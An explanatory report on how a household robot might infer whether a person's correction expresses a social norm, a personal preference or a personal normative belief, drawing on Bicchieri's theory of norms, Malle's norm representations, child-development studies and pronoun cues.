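# How a Robot Can Tell a Social Norm from a Personal Preference in a Human Correction

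## What "don't do that" leaves open

A correction is anything a person says or gestures to object to what a robot is doing or has done. Corrections can teach a household robot local expectations that no manufacturer could have listed in advance. But they tend to be short, and the person often doesn't say what rule is behind the objection or who holds it. The robot has to work out both before it can do any better with somebody else.

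Suppose Ana and Ben have a guest over for dinner. Ana has finished, while Ben and the guest are still eating. The household's robot starts to clear Ana's plate, and Ana says, "Don't do that." The robot leaves the plate where it is, as it should under any interpretation of her words. But what it should do with the next plate depends on why she objected.

### Three readings of Ana's words

Ana may simply like to keep her plate in front of her. That would be a personal preference: what one person likes or wants, with no claim that others must act accordingly. She may instead think that plates ought to stay on the table until everyone has finished, whether or not Ben or the guest has ever thought about it. That would be a personal normative belief, one person's view of what people ought to do. Or the whole household may hold everyone to that rule. Ana's correction would then express a social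 norm, a rule that people in a group prefer to follow because they expect enough others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed.

How common a behavior is does not settle whether it is a norm or a preference. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, point out that many people put milk in their coffee but nobody demands it of others, so it is a widespread preference. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do demand it of each other.

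Personal normative beliefs are easy to overlook because people may enforce them as if the group shared them. Children do this with rules they have made up themselves. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked five-year-olds to devise a way of playing with a toy, then had a puppet play with it differently. The children protested at similar rates whether they had devised the rule with others or alone. Adults are presumably more careful, but a confident objection is still weak evidence that anyone else agrees.

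The readings lead to different actions when the robot has to decide what to do with other people's plates, as in two later situations. In the first, Ana is at the table and Ben finishes while the guest is still eating. In the second, Ana is away for the evening, Ben has a guest again, and the guest finishes before Ben does.

| Reading of "Don't do that" | Ben finishes first, Ana at the table | The guest finishes first, Ana away |
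|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | The robot can clear Ben's plate; Ana has no stake in it | The robot can clear the guest's plate |
| Personal normative belief | Ana objects again; Ben and the guest would not have minded | Nobody present objects, though Ana would if she were there |
| Social norm | The plate should stay; Ben may object as readily as Ana | The plate should still stay, with no Ana there to say so |

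If Ana also objects when the robot reaches for Ben's plate, a liking for her own plate no longer explains her behaviour. She could still be acting on either a private conviction or a household rule, and the robot can tell which only from what the others do or say. The readings also permit different actions. Under the household rule, the robot may take Ana's plate as soon as the last person finishes eating, but if she just likes to keep her plate, she may want it there through coffee.

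A robot can learn only so much about norms by watching how a household behaves. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) describes a beach on a hot day where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. Both behaviours are common, but only standing in line follows a norm. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because people who comply with one usually do nothing that an observer can see. Three plates sitting on a table look the same whether a rule keeps them there or nobody has bothered to get up. Corrections are valuable partly because they give the robot evidence it can't get by watching people comply.

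Children face the same puzzle with their parents. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) describe a child who has to tidy a room and cannot tell whether tidiness is a general expectation or just something Mom likes. To test whether the difference matters to children, they had 104 children aged about three and a half help set up a pretend tea party and asked each child which plate, cup, tea and snack to use. The child then heard someone on a video call endorse a less appealing item. For two of the items, the speaker described it as what "we always use", and for the other two as what the speaker felt like using that day. Out of two chances in each case, children gave up their own choice 0.56 times on average for the norm and 0.37 times for the preference. The gap is modest, and most children stuck with what they wanted either way, but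 children of that age already give a norm more weight than one person's preference.

### Two errors

If the robot mistakes Ana's preference for a norm, it imposes her wishes on everyone. Ben would like his plate cleared, but the robot leaves it in front of him until the guest is done, and it does the same to every later guest. The opposite mistake, treating a norm as Ana's preference, leads the robot to repeat the offence with other people. It leaves Ana's plate alone but reaches for Ben's, or it hurries a guest through dinner when Ana is out.

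People also make the mistake of imposing norms. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) had three-year-olds watch an adult pull junk out of a trash bag, look at it with amusement and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. A puppet then got the same result in a different way. Nothing in the scene suggested a rule, but some children inferred one. Over four trials, children protested an average of 0.81 times when the adult had acted on purpose and 0.19 times when the adult had acted by accident. Most trials passed without protest, so this is only a tendency.

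The same result can occur in a robot without any inference, because everyone's corrections end up in one place. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a delivery robot that several scripted users correct in turn, each according to their own preference, such as which of two gaps in a wall to use. All the corrections train a single control policy, the function that chooses the robot's actions, so the robot carries what one user taught it into its work for the others. After one user left, the remaining users all preferred the other gap and kept correcting the robot, but the habit that user had taught shrank only to 15% of its original size and stayed there, because the old corrections were still in the training data. When the researchers deleted those corrections, the habit fell to about 2%.

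AI assistants that keep notes on their users have a similar problem. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how stored memories mislead assistants, includes cases in which an assistant wrongly applies a memory that is valid for one user to other people or to a decision that several people share.

Some systems address this by keeping a separate profile for each person. *CarryOn* (2026), a robot-assistance system, builds each user's profile from conversation, and its developers test that one user's profile does not leak into another user's request. This isolation suits preferences about sandwich fillings but not the rule about plates, because a robot that stores the rule only in Ana's profile will not consult it when serving Ben. The robot therefore needs to store norms elsewhere. SocialBot, the chat agent in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), does this. When a user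 named Karli tells it "I like AI", it files the statement in the part of its memory that models Karli, and it encodes norms in a separate structure. But separate stores are of little use if the robot cannot tell which one a correction belongs in.

Reinforcement learning, a common way of training robots, loses the distinction. A program learns to choose actions that earn a high score from a reward function. If Ana's objection only lowers the score for clearing plates, the score doesn't record who objected or whom the objection covers. Malle and colleagues argue that reward functions in general don't separate other people's preferences from a community's norms without further differentiation.

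The errors also differ in how likely the robot is to discover them. When it wrongly treats a norm as Ana's preference, it offends Ben, who may well say so. A polite guest may keep quiet, which makes guests riskier to learn from. When the robot wrongly treats Ana's preference as a norm, it stops clearing plates early for everyone, so it never gets the chance to learn that Ben does not mind. An overly broad prohibition can therefore last a long time. This does not make it the worse error in every case. Leaving a plate on the table for ten minutes is a small imposition, and if Ana had objected to the robot repeating something it overheard, most people would rather it were cautious with everyone.

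A personal normative belief does not fit well as either a preference or a norm. If the robot treats Ana's belief as a preference about her own plate, it will clear Ben's plate and she will object again. If it treats the belief as a norm, Ben has to live by a rule he never accepted. Even if the robot correctly infers that Ana minds and the others do not, the household still has to decide how much say she should have over Ben's plate.

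Acting on a preference or a norm is much easier once someone has said which it is. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, built a benchmark of 750 scored episodes in which AI models control a simulated household robot. The robot is given the household's rules, which apply to everyone who meets their conditions. Preferences belong to particular people, and a robot that applies one resident's preference to another fails the episode. When Margaret asks for her usual bowl, for example, the robot has to bring the blue one she named earlier, not the green one that Arthur called his. The six models compared passed an average of 87.4% of the episodes that required remembering individuals in this way. The models also had little trouble with stated norms, even odd ones. When the researchers reversed some norms, so that children were to eat before their elders, for instance, the models passed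 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original norms. In all these episodes the robot is told the rule, whereas Ana's robot has only an objection to go on.

### Who is covered, and when

So far the question has been about social scope, meaning the set of people a correction binds or protects. That set may be the speaker alone, the household or a wider community. A correction can bind some people and protect others. For example, a rule about plates binds whoever clears the table, including the robot, and protects whoever is still eating.

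A correction also has a situational scope, which is the set of situations it applies to, regardless of who is involved. Ana may have meant only dinners with guests, or every meal, even a bowl of cereal. She may have meant plates but not glasses. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this scope, which it calls a correction's "reach". In its opening example, a robot sets a glass of water next to a laptop, near the edge of a table, and someone says, "Not there." The person could mean that the glass shouldn't be near the laptop or that it shouldn't be near the edge, and these rules conflict once someone moves the laptop to the middle of the table. The robot may repeat its mistake in a new arrangement if it reads the correction too narrowly, or avoid places that were fine if it reads it too broadly.

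These errors resemble the ones about people, but situational scope and social scope vary independently. Ana might want to keep her plate at every meal for the rest of her life, which is one person's preference with a very wide situational scope. A household might require everyone to wait, but only at holiday dinners. One rule in *LUDIUS* forbids the use of speakers between ten at night and seven in the morning, so it covers everyone in the house for nine hours a day. A robot could work out precisely which meals Ana had in mind and still not know whether Ben cares. The rest of this report is about social scope.

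### Starting with a guess and revising it

Ana would have said much the same words under all three readings, so the robot can't tell which is right from "don't do that" alone. It can instead give each reading a probability and update it as evidence comes in. To do this, it needs a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability the robot gives a reading before it counts the evidence in hand. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that evidence is under one reading than under another.

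People seem to reason about norms in roughly this way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two short stories, one about returning trays in a restaurant and one about littering. In their model, people share norms, while each person's desires are private. When a man dropped paper in the street, participants became less confident that a norm against littering existed, then more confident again when they learned that a bystander had asked him to pick it up. For the littering story, people's judgements had a correlation of 0.93 with a model that included both norms and desires, 0.77 with a model that included only desires, and 0.46 with one that included only norms. The models differed less clearly on the tray story. In both stories, the bystander's objection also raised people's estimate of what the bystander personally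 wanted. The robot has the same difficulty with Ana, because an objection is evidence for both a norm and a private wish.

To tell the two apart, the robot needs evidence that is more probable under one than under the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot combines the two readings on which only Ana minds into one hypothesis and compares it with a household norm, which it gives a prior probability of one in four. A few minutes later Ben finishes while the guest is still eating, and he too waves the robot away from his plate. Ben would do this 60% of the time if the household has the norm, and 20% of the time if only Ana minds, since he sometimes has his own reasons for keeping a plate. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3.

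Imagine a hundred dinners like this one. In 25 of them the norm exists, and Ben waves the robot away in 15 of those. In the other 75 only Ana minds, and Ben waves the robot away in 15 of those too. So the norm exists in half of the 30 dinners where Ben waves the robot away, and the robot's probability rises from 25% to 50%. A quicker method is to multiply the prior odds of 1 to 3 by the likelihood ratio of 3, which gives odds of 1 to 1. Ana's original words have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they barely change the odds.

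The robot's prior matters as much as the evidence. If the robot had started at 75%, perhaps because it already knew that many families wait for the last person to finish, the same wave of Ben's hand would have raised its estimate to 90%.

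## What makes a rule a social norm

To estimate the probability that Ana and Ben have a household norm, the robot needs to know what would be true of them if they did. Theorists still disagree about this. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave one of the most influential answers in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006).

### Bicchieri's conditions

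Her definition starts from a rule, a type of situation and a population, which can be as small as a few people or as large as a nation. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough of its members meet these conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow the rule in those situations, on condition that they believe that
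   - enough others follow it (the empirical expectation), and
   - enough others expect them to follow it (the normative expectation).

Ana's empirical expectation would be that Ben leaves plates on the table until everyone has finished. Her normative expectation would be that Ben thinks she ought to do the same. Bicchieri uses "ought" to mean an obligation, whereas "one ought to drive on the right side of the road" is mostly advice about staying safe.

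Some people comply only if there may be consequences. For them, Bicchieri defines a stronger version of the normative expectation, the belief that enough others expect them to comply, want them to comply and may reward or punish them. The punishment can be as mild as a reprimand, so Ana's "Don't do that" would qualify. Other people comply without the prospect of reward or punishment because they accept that others' expectations of them are reasonable.

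Someone can know a rule, hold both expectations and still break it. A person cutting a cake may expect others to divide it equally and believe that they expect the same of her, yet take a bigger piece when nobody is watching. She follows a norm only if she prefers to comply and would lose that preference if she stopped believing either that others comply or that they expect her to.

Because the preference to follow a norm is conditional, a norm can exist in a population that is not following it. It can also shape behaviour without visible compliance. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who all recognised a norm of reciprocity and avoided it by repairing their leaking roofs at night, so that nobody could offer help and expect a favour in return.

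The number of people needed varies from norm to norm, and each person may have her own threshold. In a small group, Bicchieri expects practically everyone to be ready to follow the rule if the others do. So in a household of two, if Ana is ready to follow the rule but Ben is not, there is no norm, however firmly Ana states the rule.

### Why the preference depends on other people

Bicchieri thinks people need social norms when their interests partly conflict but they can all gain from restraint. At dinner, for example, Ana may want her dirty plate cleared as soon as she finishes, but everyone eats more comfortably if nobody feels hurried.

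Her standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Someone who cares only about the money will defect, because that pays more whatever the other player does. A player who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting against a cooperator third, and cooperating alone last.

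Her best choice now depends on what she expects the other player to do. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to her, in that order, and she thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *q*. Cooperating is then worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 3*q*, on average, and defecting is worth 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − *q*. Cooperating is better when *q* is above one half. Other values would move this threshold but not remove it. Such a threshold fits what happens in repeated games of this kind, where cooperation starts high and drops steeply once some players defect. If Ana is following a norm, her patience with dirty plates should likewise depend on Ben's.

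### Rules that lack a condition

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and would be puzzled to see a neighbour without one. But each of them wears a coat to keep warm and would go on doing so if everyone else stopped. Bicchieri calls this a collective habit. People expect others to do the same, but their own preference doesn't depend on what others do. A personal preference doesn't depend on that either, and nobody else needs to share it. Ana can like keeping her plate in front of her whatever Ben does with his.

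The same behavior can also be a habit for some people and a norm for others. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bicchieri's later work gives the example of handwashing. Many people wash their hands for their own health, whatever others do, while some may do it to contribute to public health, depending on what others do and expect. Similarly, Ben might leave plates alone because he likes to linger, and Ana because she thinks Ben would mind.

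Conventions depend on what others do. Traders on a stock-exchange floor signal with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who makes up her own signals loses a sale, but nobody condemns her. Her own interest is reason enough to use the shared signals, so the convention doesn't need a normative expectation. Placing a knife and fork side by side to show that one has finished eating works in much the same way. Bicchieri treats conventions as a stable kind of "descriptive norm", a wider category that includes fashions and involves only the empirical expectation.

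A rule of etiquette like the plate rule can be a social norm, because a convention can turn into one when breaking it hurts other people or when following it comes to signal status or respect. Table manners changed in this way. In the thirteenth century people excused a peasant who slurped from his spoon, but a nobleman who did the same could expect contempt. Resentment helps tell a social norm from a convention, because people who resent a breach usually think they were entitled to better. Ana's annoyance would therefore be evidence against a mere convention, but not against a private conviction, which can make people just as cross.

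With a moral rule, other people's conduct is not a reason to comply. Bicchieri writes that she would feel repugnance at killing even in a world without rules or rights. She also acknowledges that commitments like this can give way where violence is routine, so in practice the line between moral rules and social norms is not sharp. The same rule can fall on either side, depending on why a person follows it. In *Nudging with Care*, Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) note that many Muslim women wear the veil proudly as a sign of religious identity, while others wear it only because they could face severe sanctions if they did not.

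A personal normative belief is easy to confuse with a normative expectation. Ana has the belief if she thinks people ought to wait, and the expectation if she thinks Ben believes they ought to. She might believe in waiting while knowing that Ben finds it fussy, or find it fussy herself and wait for Ben's sake. If she would insist on waiting whatever anyone else did or thought, her belief works like a moral rule that only she holds, and other people would have to adopt it for it to become a social norm.

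### When expectations conflict

People usually expect others to do roughly what those others think people ought to do, so it is hard to tell whether expectations about what others do matter more than expectations about what they approve of. Bicchieri and Xiao (2009), in *Do the Right Thing*, separated the two with a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, receives money and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. They shifted dictators' expectations about other dictators towards either selfishness or fairness, so that a dictator could expect others to approve of one thing and do another.

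When what dictators expected others to do conflicted with what they expected others to think right, the first expectation significantly predicted their own choices. The second had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for the first. Bicchieri and Dimant compare this to a prominent sign against littering in a place full of garbage.

The experiment measured only people's own behavior, and people may object to things they would do themselves. It still suggests that a household norm can weaken when what people see at the table changes, including what the robot does. If the robot clears plates early every night, Ana and Ben may get used to it and stop caring about a rule they would otherwise have kept. After a few months, the robot could then infer little from a lack of objections about whether there was a norm when it arrived.

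### Prevalence and demand

A robot can't observe conditional preferences directly. In 2019, Malle and colleagues proposed a definition, with artificial agents in mind, that is closer to what a robot can observe. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it (prevalence) and demand that others follow it (normative demand). Putting milk in coffee is not a norm under this definition, because many people do it but don't demand it of others. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people do both.

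Their definition leaves out sanctions, because a community might uphold a norm so reliably that it never needs to punish anyone. It also leaves out Bicchieri's conditional preference, but their definition of compliance includes something similar. A person complies with a norm only if she tries to follow it because others follow it and demand it. If Ben leaves his plate alone because he is deep in conversation, he is not complying with a norm.

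In 2020 Malle and colleagues wrote the definition as a list of five parts, N = ⟨S, C, A, D*f*, P⟩:

| Part | Meaning | A possible entry for the plate rule |
|---|---|---|
| S | The community | Ana and Ben's household |
| C | The context | A meal at which someone is still eating |
| A | The action | Clearing a plate |
| D*f* | Deontic force: how strongly people demand or prohibit the action, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions | −0.4, if they frown on it without forbidding it |
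| P | Prevalence: how far the community complies | 0.9, if they nearly always wait |

The entries in the last column are invented, but they show how little of the table a robot can fill in from one correction. From "Don't do that", the robot can identify the action fairly well and learn that Ana, at least, gives it a force below zero. Her tone may hint at how far below. The community, the context and the prevalence stay blank. The researchers allow an agent to store a range for force and for prevalence when it is unsure, and after one objection the range for prevalence should still be very wide.

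Malle and colleagues observe that when a community changes, people sometimes still strongly demand a behavior after compliance has started to decline. If compliance falls far enough, the rule is no longer a norm under their definition, though some philosophers would still call it one.

### Norms that few people follow

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood identify norms with shared normative attitudes, according to Galoob and Hill's *Norms, Attitudes, and Compliance* (2015). These attitudes include judging that an act is forbidden, expecting others to refrain from it, and resenting them when they don't. On this account, a principle is a norm in a group if a significant proportion of the members have such attitudes towards it, and a significant proportion know that this is so. Nobody has to comply, so a group could have a norm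 against urinating in public swimming pools even if its members routinely did it, as long as they disapproved of it and knew that others disapproved too.

The four philosophers also object to Bicchieri's use of preferences. They imagine the Chastians, who behave chastely but would want to live under an unchaste norm if others followed it and expected the same of them. Bicchieri's account seems to imply that the Chastians already have the unchaste norm, which is odd, since none of them thinks anyone ought to be unchaste. She might reply that her first condition fails because they don't know of any such rule. The objection also matters less for a robot that acts only on norms people currently follow. But it shows that what people would do in other circumstances can be a poor guide to the standards they now hold each other to.

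The accounts can classify the same correction differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both think they ought to wait before stacking their plates, and each knows that the other thinks so, but on most nights they are tired and stack them as soon as they finish. The robot does the same and Ana objects. She is voicing a norm according to Brennan and colleagues, but not according to Malle and colleagues, because she and Ben rarely follow the rule. Bicchieri would say that the norm may exist, if Ana and Ben would both wait given the right expectations, but that they are not following it.

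If neither Ana nor Ben minds the robot clearing plates early, but each thinks the other does, they may both wait politely every night, and Ana may stop the robot for Ben's sake. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. On Bicchieri's account, the household can have a norm and follow it, because the norm depends on what each believes about the other. On Brennan and colleagues' account, it has no norm, because neither person disapproves of early clearing. Malle and colleagues' definition would probably count it as a norm if the two also correct each other, because they make real demands of each other, even if for mistaken reasons.

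When the robot decides when to clear the next plate, the attitudes matter more in the tired household, because Ben disapproves of early clearing in principle and may say so, even though he does it himself. In the polite household, everyone waits because of the expectations, and the robot should wait too until someone corrects the misunderstanding. A robot that recorded only "norm" or "no norm" would miss this difference, so it would do better to keep separate estimates of what people do, what they think is right and what they believe others think.

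### What one objection can establish

All three accounts treat a norm as a fact about several people, but an objection comes from one person. In a two-person household where Ana and Ben both follow a norm, Bicchieri's conditions require each of them to know the rule, prefer to follow it under the right conditions, believe that the other follows it, and believe that the other expects them to follow it. That makes eight facts, four about each person. Ana's objection to losing a plate is direct evidence only of her own attitude, and it doesn't establish all four facts about her, because she would also object if she simply liked to keep the plate.

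Her beliefs about Ben are some evidence about him, since she has presumably eaten with him many times. But people can be badly wrong about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a study in which all the landlords interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A landlord asked about the local norm could have given a sincere but mistaken answer.

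A person who objects may also help create the norm they seem to be reporting. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2026), in *What are social norms?*, argue that people make a norm by communicating enough support for it to each other, and that neither attitudes nor compliance make one. In one of their examples, a neighbour announces at a meeting that it has become good practice to keep the noise down after ten at night. Everyone nods and sees everyone else nod, which creates or renews the norm.

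On this view, Ana's household might have no norm when she speaks but have one a minute later if Ben agrees. Her words alone would not create one. Dietrich and Spiekermann allow that a dictator who orders everyone to wear blue creates a requirement, but they don't count it as a social norm. The robot therefore has to consider how old its evidence is. If Ben cleared plates early last month, that is weaker evidence of the household's rule once he has agreed with Ana.

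### Questions the robot could try to answer

The definitions suggest three questions about Ana's objection. Would she object if the plate were Ben's? Would she still object if everyone else cleared early? Would Ben object too? The table lists the answers to expect for each kind of reason, assuming Ana has only that kind.

| Ana's reason | If the plate were Ben's | If everyone else cleared early | Would Ben object too? |
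|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference for keeping her plate | She doesn't object | She still wants her own plate left | Only if he happens to like the same thing |
| Personal normative belief that she holds unconditionally | She objects | She still objects | Only if he happens to agree |
| Moral rule that she and Ben share | She objects | She still objects | Yes |
| Social norm of the household | She objects | She eventually stops objecting | Yes |

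The robot should not take Ben's plate just to see what Ana does. Malle and colleagues warn against letting machines learn norms by trial and error on people. The robot can watch what happens when Ben starts to take the guest's plate himself, though Ana may let Ben do things she would not let a robot do. It could also ask her whether she meant her own plate or everyone's. It would learn a good deal from her answer about whose plates she minds about, but it still could not be certain what Ben thinks.

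Asking Ana what she would do if everyone else cleared early is less reliable. Bicchieri considers a man who always tells the truth and asks whether he would still do so if people systematically lied. He has probably never thought about it and would have to work out an answer on the spot, and the same may be true of Ana. If relatives who stack their plates as they finish came to stay for a week, the robot could see whether she kept objecting. Even then, she might keep objecting for a while in the hope of restoring the rule, or stop at once out of politeness.

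The robot needs to get the answer about Ben from Ben himself. If it asks Ana what he would say, it learns her normative expectation, which may be as wrong as the landlords' were. Comparing her answer with his would reveal the kind of misunderstanding that keeps people waiting in the polite household.

Ben's answer has limits too, because Ana may have other people in mind. Bicchieri and Dimant call the people whose conduct and opinions influence someone's choice a "reference network". In work on sanitation in India, they were surprised to find that this network included family and close friends but not neighbours. Ana may have learned to wait from her parents and still care what they would think. Ben's indifference would then show that his household has no such norm, without showing that Ana made the rule up.

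The robot doesn't need to answer all three questions before the next dinner. A shared moral rule and a household norm both require it to leave Ben's plate alone, so it usually doesn't need to know how Ana would behave if everyone else cleared early. It benefits more from finding out whether she minds about other people's plates, and whether Ben does.

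## What the wording shows

The robot learns nothing about Ben's plate or Ben's opinion from "Don't do that". Ana could instead have called early clearing rude, said "We don't do that", or said only that she didn't like it.

Developmental psychologists have to interpret similar objections from children to what a playmate or puppet does. *Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* (Göckeritz, Schmidt and Tomasello, 2014) treats words such as "must", "ought" and "wrong" as clear signs that a child has a norm in mind. It treats "Don't do it!" as ambiguous, because the child may be expressing only a personal preference. The clearest protests also refer to people in general, as in "That's how one must do it".

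### How psychologists sort children's words

Göckeritz and colleagues used this distinction to study five-year-olds playing with a four-metre marble run. Three children had to work together to get the marbles into a bucket, and no adult told them how. Six groups played on two days. On the third day, each of the 18 experienced children played with two newcomers. Coders then sorted what the children said into three main types.

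| Type | How coders recognised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | A signal word such as "must", "may", "right" or "wrong", or a phrase about where things "go" or "belong" | "The marble goes in there." |
| Imperative | The form of a command, with or without a verb | "Not like this!" |
| Descriptive | Any other statement or question about the game | "I am rolling the marble now." |

The coders also noted whether a normative or descriptive sentence applied beyond the current situation. "You must put the marble here" is normative but concerns one child and one marble, whereas "One must do it like this" covers anyone who plays. They treated every command as applying only to the current situation.

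Of the 9,614 utterances the researchers analysed, only 734 (8%) were normative, while 2,516 (26%) were imperative. Normative language peaked when a group first encountered the game and again when newcomers joined, and then declined. Children almost never used normative sentences about people in general until there were newcomers to teach. Once a group had agreed on how to play, its members mostly directed each other with plain commands.

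A bare command is poor evidence of a personal preference. Ana may say "Don't do that" because the rule is so familiar at her table that she sees no need to state it. If the household treats the robot as a newcomer, the robot may hear the whole rule in its first week and only commands after that.

Adults can also take a bare command as a rule. In *Language matters*, Kuang and Bicchieri (2024) gave 1,450 people ten tokens each and let them donate any number to a charity. Of those who first read a plain instruction to donate all ten, 35% did so, compared with 29% of those who read that people "should" donate them all and 12% of those who read that "most people think one should". When asked what the message meant, 61% of those who had read the plain command described it as a rule or as part of the instructions. They clearly didn't take it as a personal preference, though they probably gave it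 more authority than they would give one diner's objection, because participants in an experiment expect instructions.

The coding scheme would also need changes before a robot could use it. "We always leave the plates until everyone has finished" contains none of the signal words, so a strict coder would class it as descriptive, along with "I don't like that". "Rude" isn't on the list either. But the coders counted "They are all in the wrong bucket" as normative, although the child was talking about marbles that had missed their target. Göckeritz and colleagues kept the list strict to avoid seeing norms where there were none. A robot has to consider more than signal words, including whom the sentence is about and how general it is.

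### Words for obligation and offence

"Wrong", "rude" and "not allowed" all suggest more than dislike. Words like these also differ in strength, and people largely agree on the order. *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (Malle, 2020) reports four studies that found this agreement. In the last study, participants imagined joining a community and having someone teach them its norms. For each word the teacher might use to describe a behaviour, they rated how strongly the community tries to deter that behaviour, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"). The average rating was 4.25 for "frowned upon", 5.89 for "objectionable", 7.31 for "unacceptable", 9.47 for "barred" and 10.58 for "forbidden".

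Malle did not test "wrong" or "rude". The tested word closest to "not allowed" was "disallowed", which people in an earlier study in the series rated about as strong as "unacceptable". A robot that stores the force of a prohibition as a number between 0 and −1 could convert the ratings to that scale, with "frowned upon" at about −0.3 and "forbidden" at nearly −1. The conversion would be rough, because Malle does not know whether equal differences in the ratings reflect equal differences in force.

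These ratings only help the robot judge how strong a norm is, because the participants already knew that the speaker was describing a community's norms. Ana's robot doesn't know whether she is describing a norm or her own preference. She could call early clearing "unacceptable" even if nobody else agreed. If she said people "frown on" it, her wording would be weaker, but she would be making a stronger claim about what others think. The robot should therefore not assume that a forceful correction has wide support.

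"Not allowed" doesn't specify who forbids the action. If Ana set up the robot and gives it orders, "You're not allowed to take that" may mean only that she has forbidden it. Li and colleagues avoided phrases such as "one should" and "the rule is" for a similar reason in their tea-party experiment, which tested whether children respect conventions. A child who hears such a phrase may just be obeying the speaker.

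"Rude" brings in other people differently, since an act is usually rude to somebody. If Ana says it's rude to clear a plate while others are eating, she is objecting on behalf of Ben and the guest, so her objection is unlikely to come from fondness for her own plate. Ben might not feel slighted, though. "Wrong" is less helpful, because "That's wrong" can also mean the robot has made a practical mistake, such as picking up a plate that still has food on it.

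### "You", "we" and "I"

English speakers can also express a norm without any word for obligation, as in "You cover your mouth when you sneeze". Here "you" means people in general, and psychologists call it generic "you".

In *Generic You*, Orvell, Kross and Gelman (2017) studied when adults use "you" to mean people in general. In one experiment, described in Popular Science's *Why we say “you” even when we mean “I”*, they asked some people what you should do with an object such as a hammer and others what they liked to do with it. In another, everyone answered the same questions, such as "What do you do on a rainy day?", but half were told to think about what should and should not be done, and half about what is liked and disliked.

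People used generic "you" more often when they were thinking about norms, and "I" more often when they were thinking about preferences. Orvell (2019), in *Linguistic Shifts*, gives the example of the question "Where do you go to relax?" Someone thinking about norms might answer "You go somewhere quiet", while someone thinking about preferences might say "I like to go to the spa".

Children make the same distinction early. *That's how “you” do it* (2018) reports that 132 children aged three to ten tended to answer "What do you do with bikes?" with generic "you" and to answer "What do you like to do with bikes?" with "I". A second study found the same tendency in 28 children aged two to four when they talked with their parents.

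Listeners draw the matching inference, though not strongly. Orvell showed 102 adults unfamiliar objects with invented names and described two people using each one differently. One might say, "You look through a snegg", and the other, "I'm blowing through a snegg". Participants picked the "you" version as the correct use 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The verbs differed as well as the pronouns. In a second experiment, where only the pronoun differed, the figure fell to 57.6%.

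Three further experiments concerned the customs of an imaginary planet called Zorp, such as showing respect for a host by leaving the clearing up to them. In the first, participants rated their confidence that a custom was the right way to do things at 4.43 out of 7 when a resident described it with "you", and 4.07 when a resident used "I".

Participants' confidence depended more on what they knew about the speaker than on the pronoun. In the last two experiments, Orvell told some participants that everyone on Zorp knew the customs, and told others that some residents were new and did not. Being told that everyone knew the customs raised confidence by 0.98 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other. Hearing "you" instead of "I" raised it by 0.22 and 0.28. So if Ana and the guest object in the same words, the robot should give Ana's objection more weight as evidence of a household norm,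 and how well each of them knows the household may matter more than the pronoun either one uses.

Ana may say "we" more often than "you" about her own household. *Learning the rules of the game* (Orvell, Elli and colleagues, 2022) tested both pronouns with 146 children aged four to nine. Children tended to treat an action as correct when the speaker described it with generic "you" or "we" instead of "I", and to pick that speaker as the one who follows the rules. The effect was stronger when they heard the generic version first, and it did not vary significantly with age.

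A correction that uses "we" is also a claim about particular people. If Ana says "We don't do that", she probably includes Ben, who is sitting beside her and can disagree. But she might mean the family she grew up in, or polite people everywhere. Generic "you", as in "You don't do that", is even less specific about the group.

Ana could truthfully say "I don't like it when you do that" under all three readings, even though it sounds like a preference, because people who hold a norm usually dislike seeing it broken. Her wording is evidence only because she chose to speak for herself when she could have spoken for others. How much the robot learns from that choice depends on how often people with a norm in mind speak that way.

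### What Spanish adds

In *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers*, Salvador, Orvell and colleagues (2022) asked more than 800 Spanish speakers to explain life on Earth to an alien, including how you celebrate a birthday. As in the English experiments, some participants were thinking about norms and others about preferences.

Spanish speakers often leave out "you" because the verb already shows who is meant. When the questions included the pronoun, about 16% of answers about norms used generic wording, compared with 7% of answers about preferences. When the questions left it out, the figures were 55% and 38%. Generic wording was 2.3 times as common for norms as for preferences with the pronoun, but only 1.4 times as common without it, so it is a useful but modest cue.

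First-person wording was an even weaker cue when the questions included the pronoun. Roughly 64% of answers about norms were in the first person, compared with 72% of answers about preferences. The gap was wider when the questions left the pronoun out, at 29% for norms and 49% for preferences. A robot that treats every "I" as a sign of a preference would therefore misclassify many norms.

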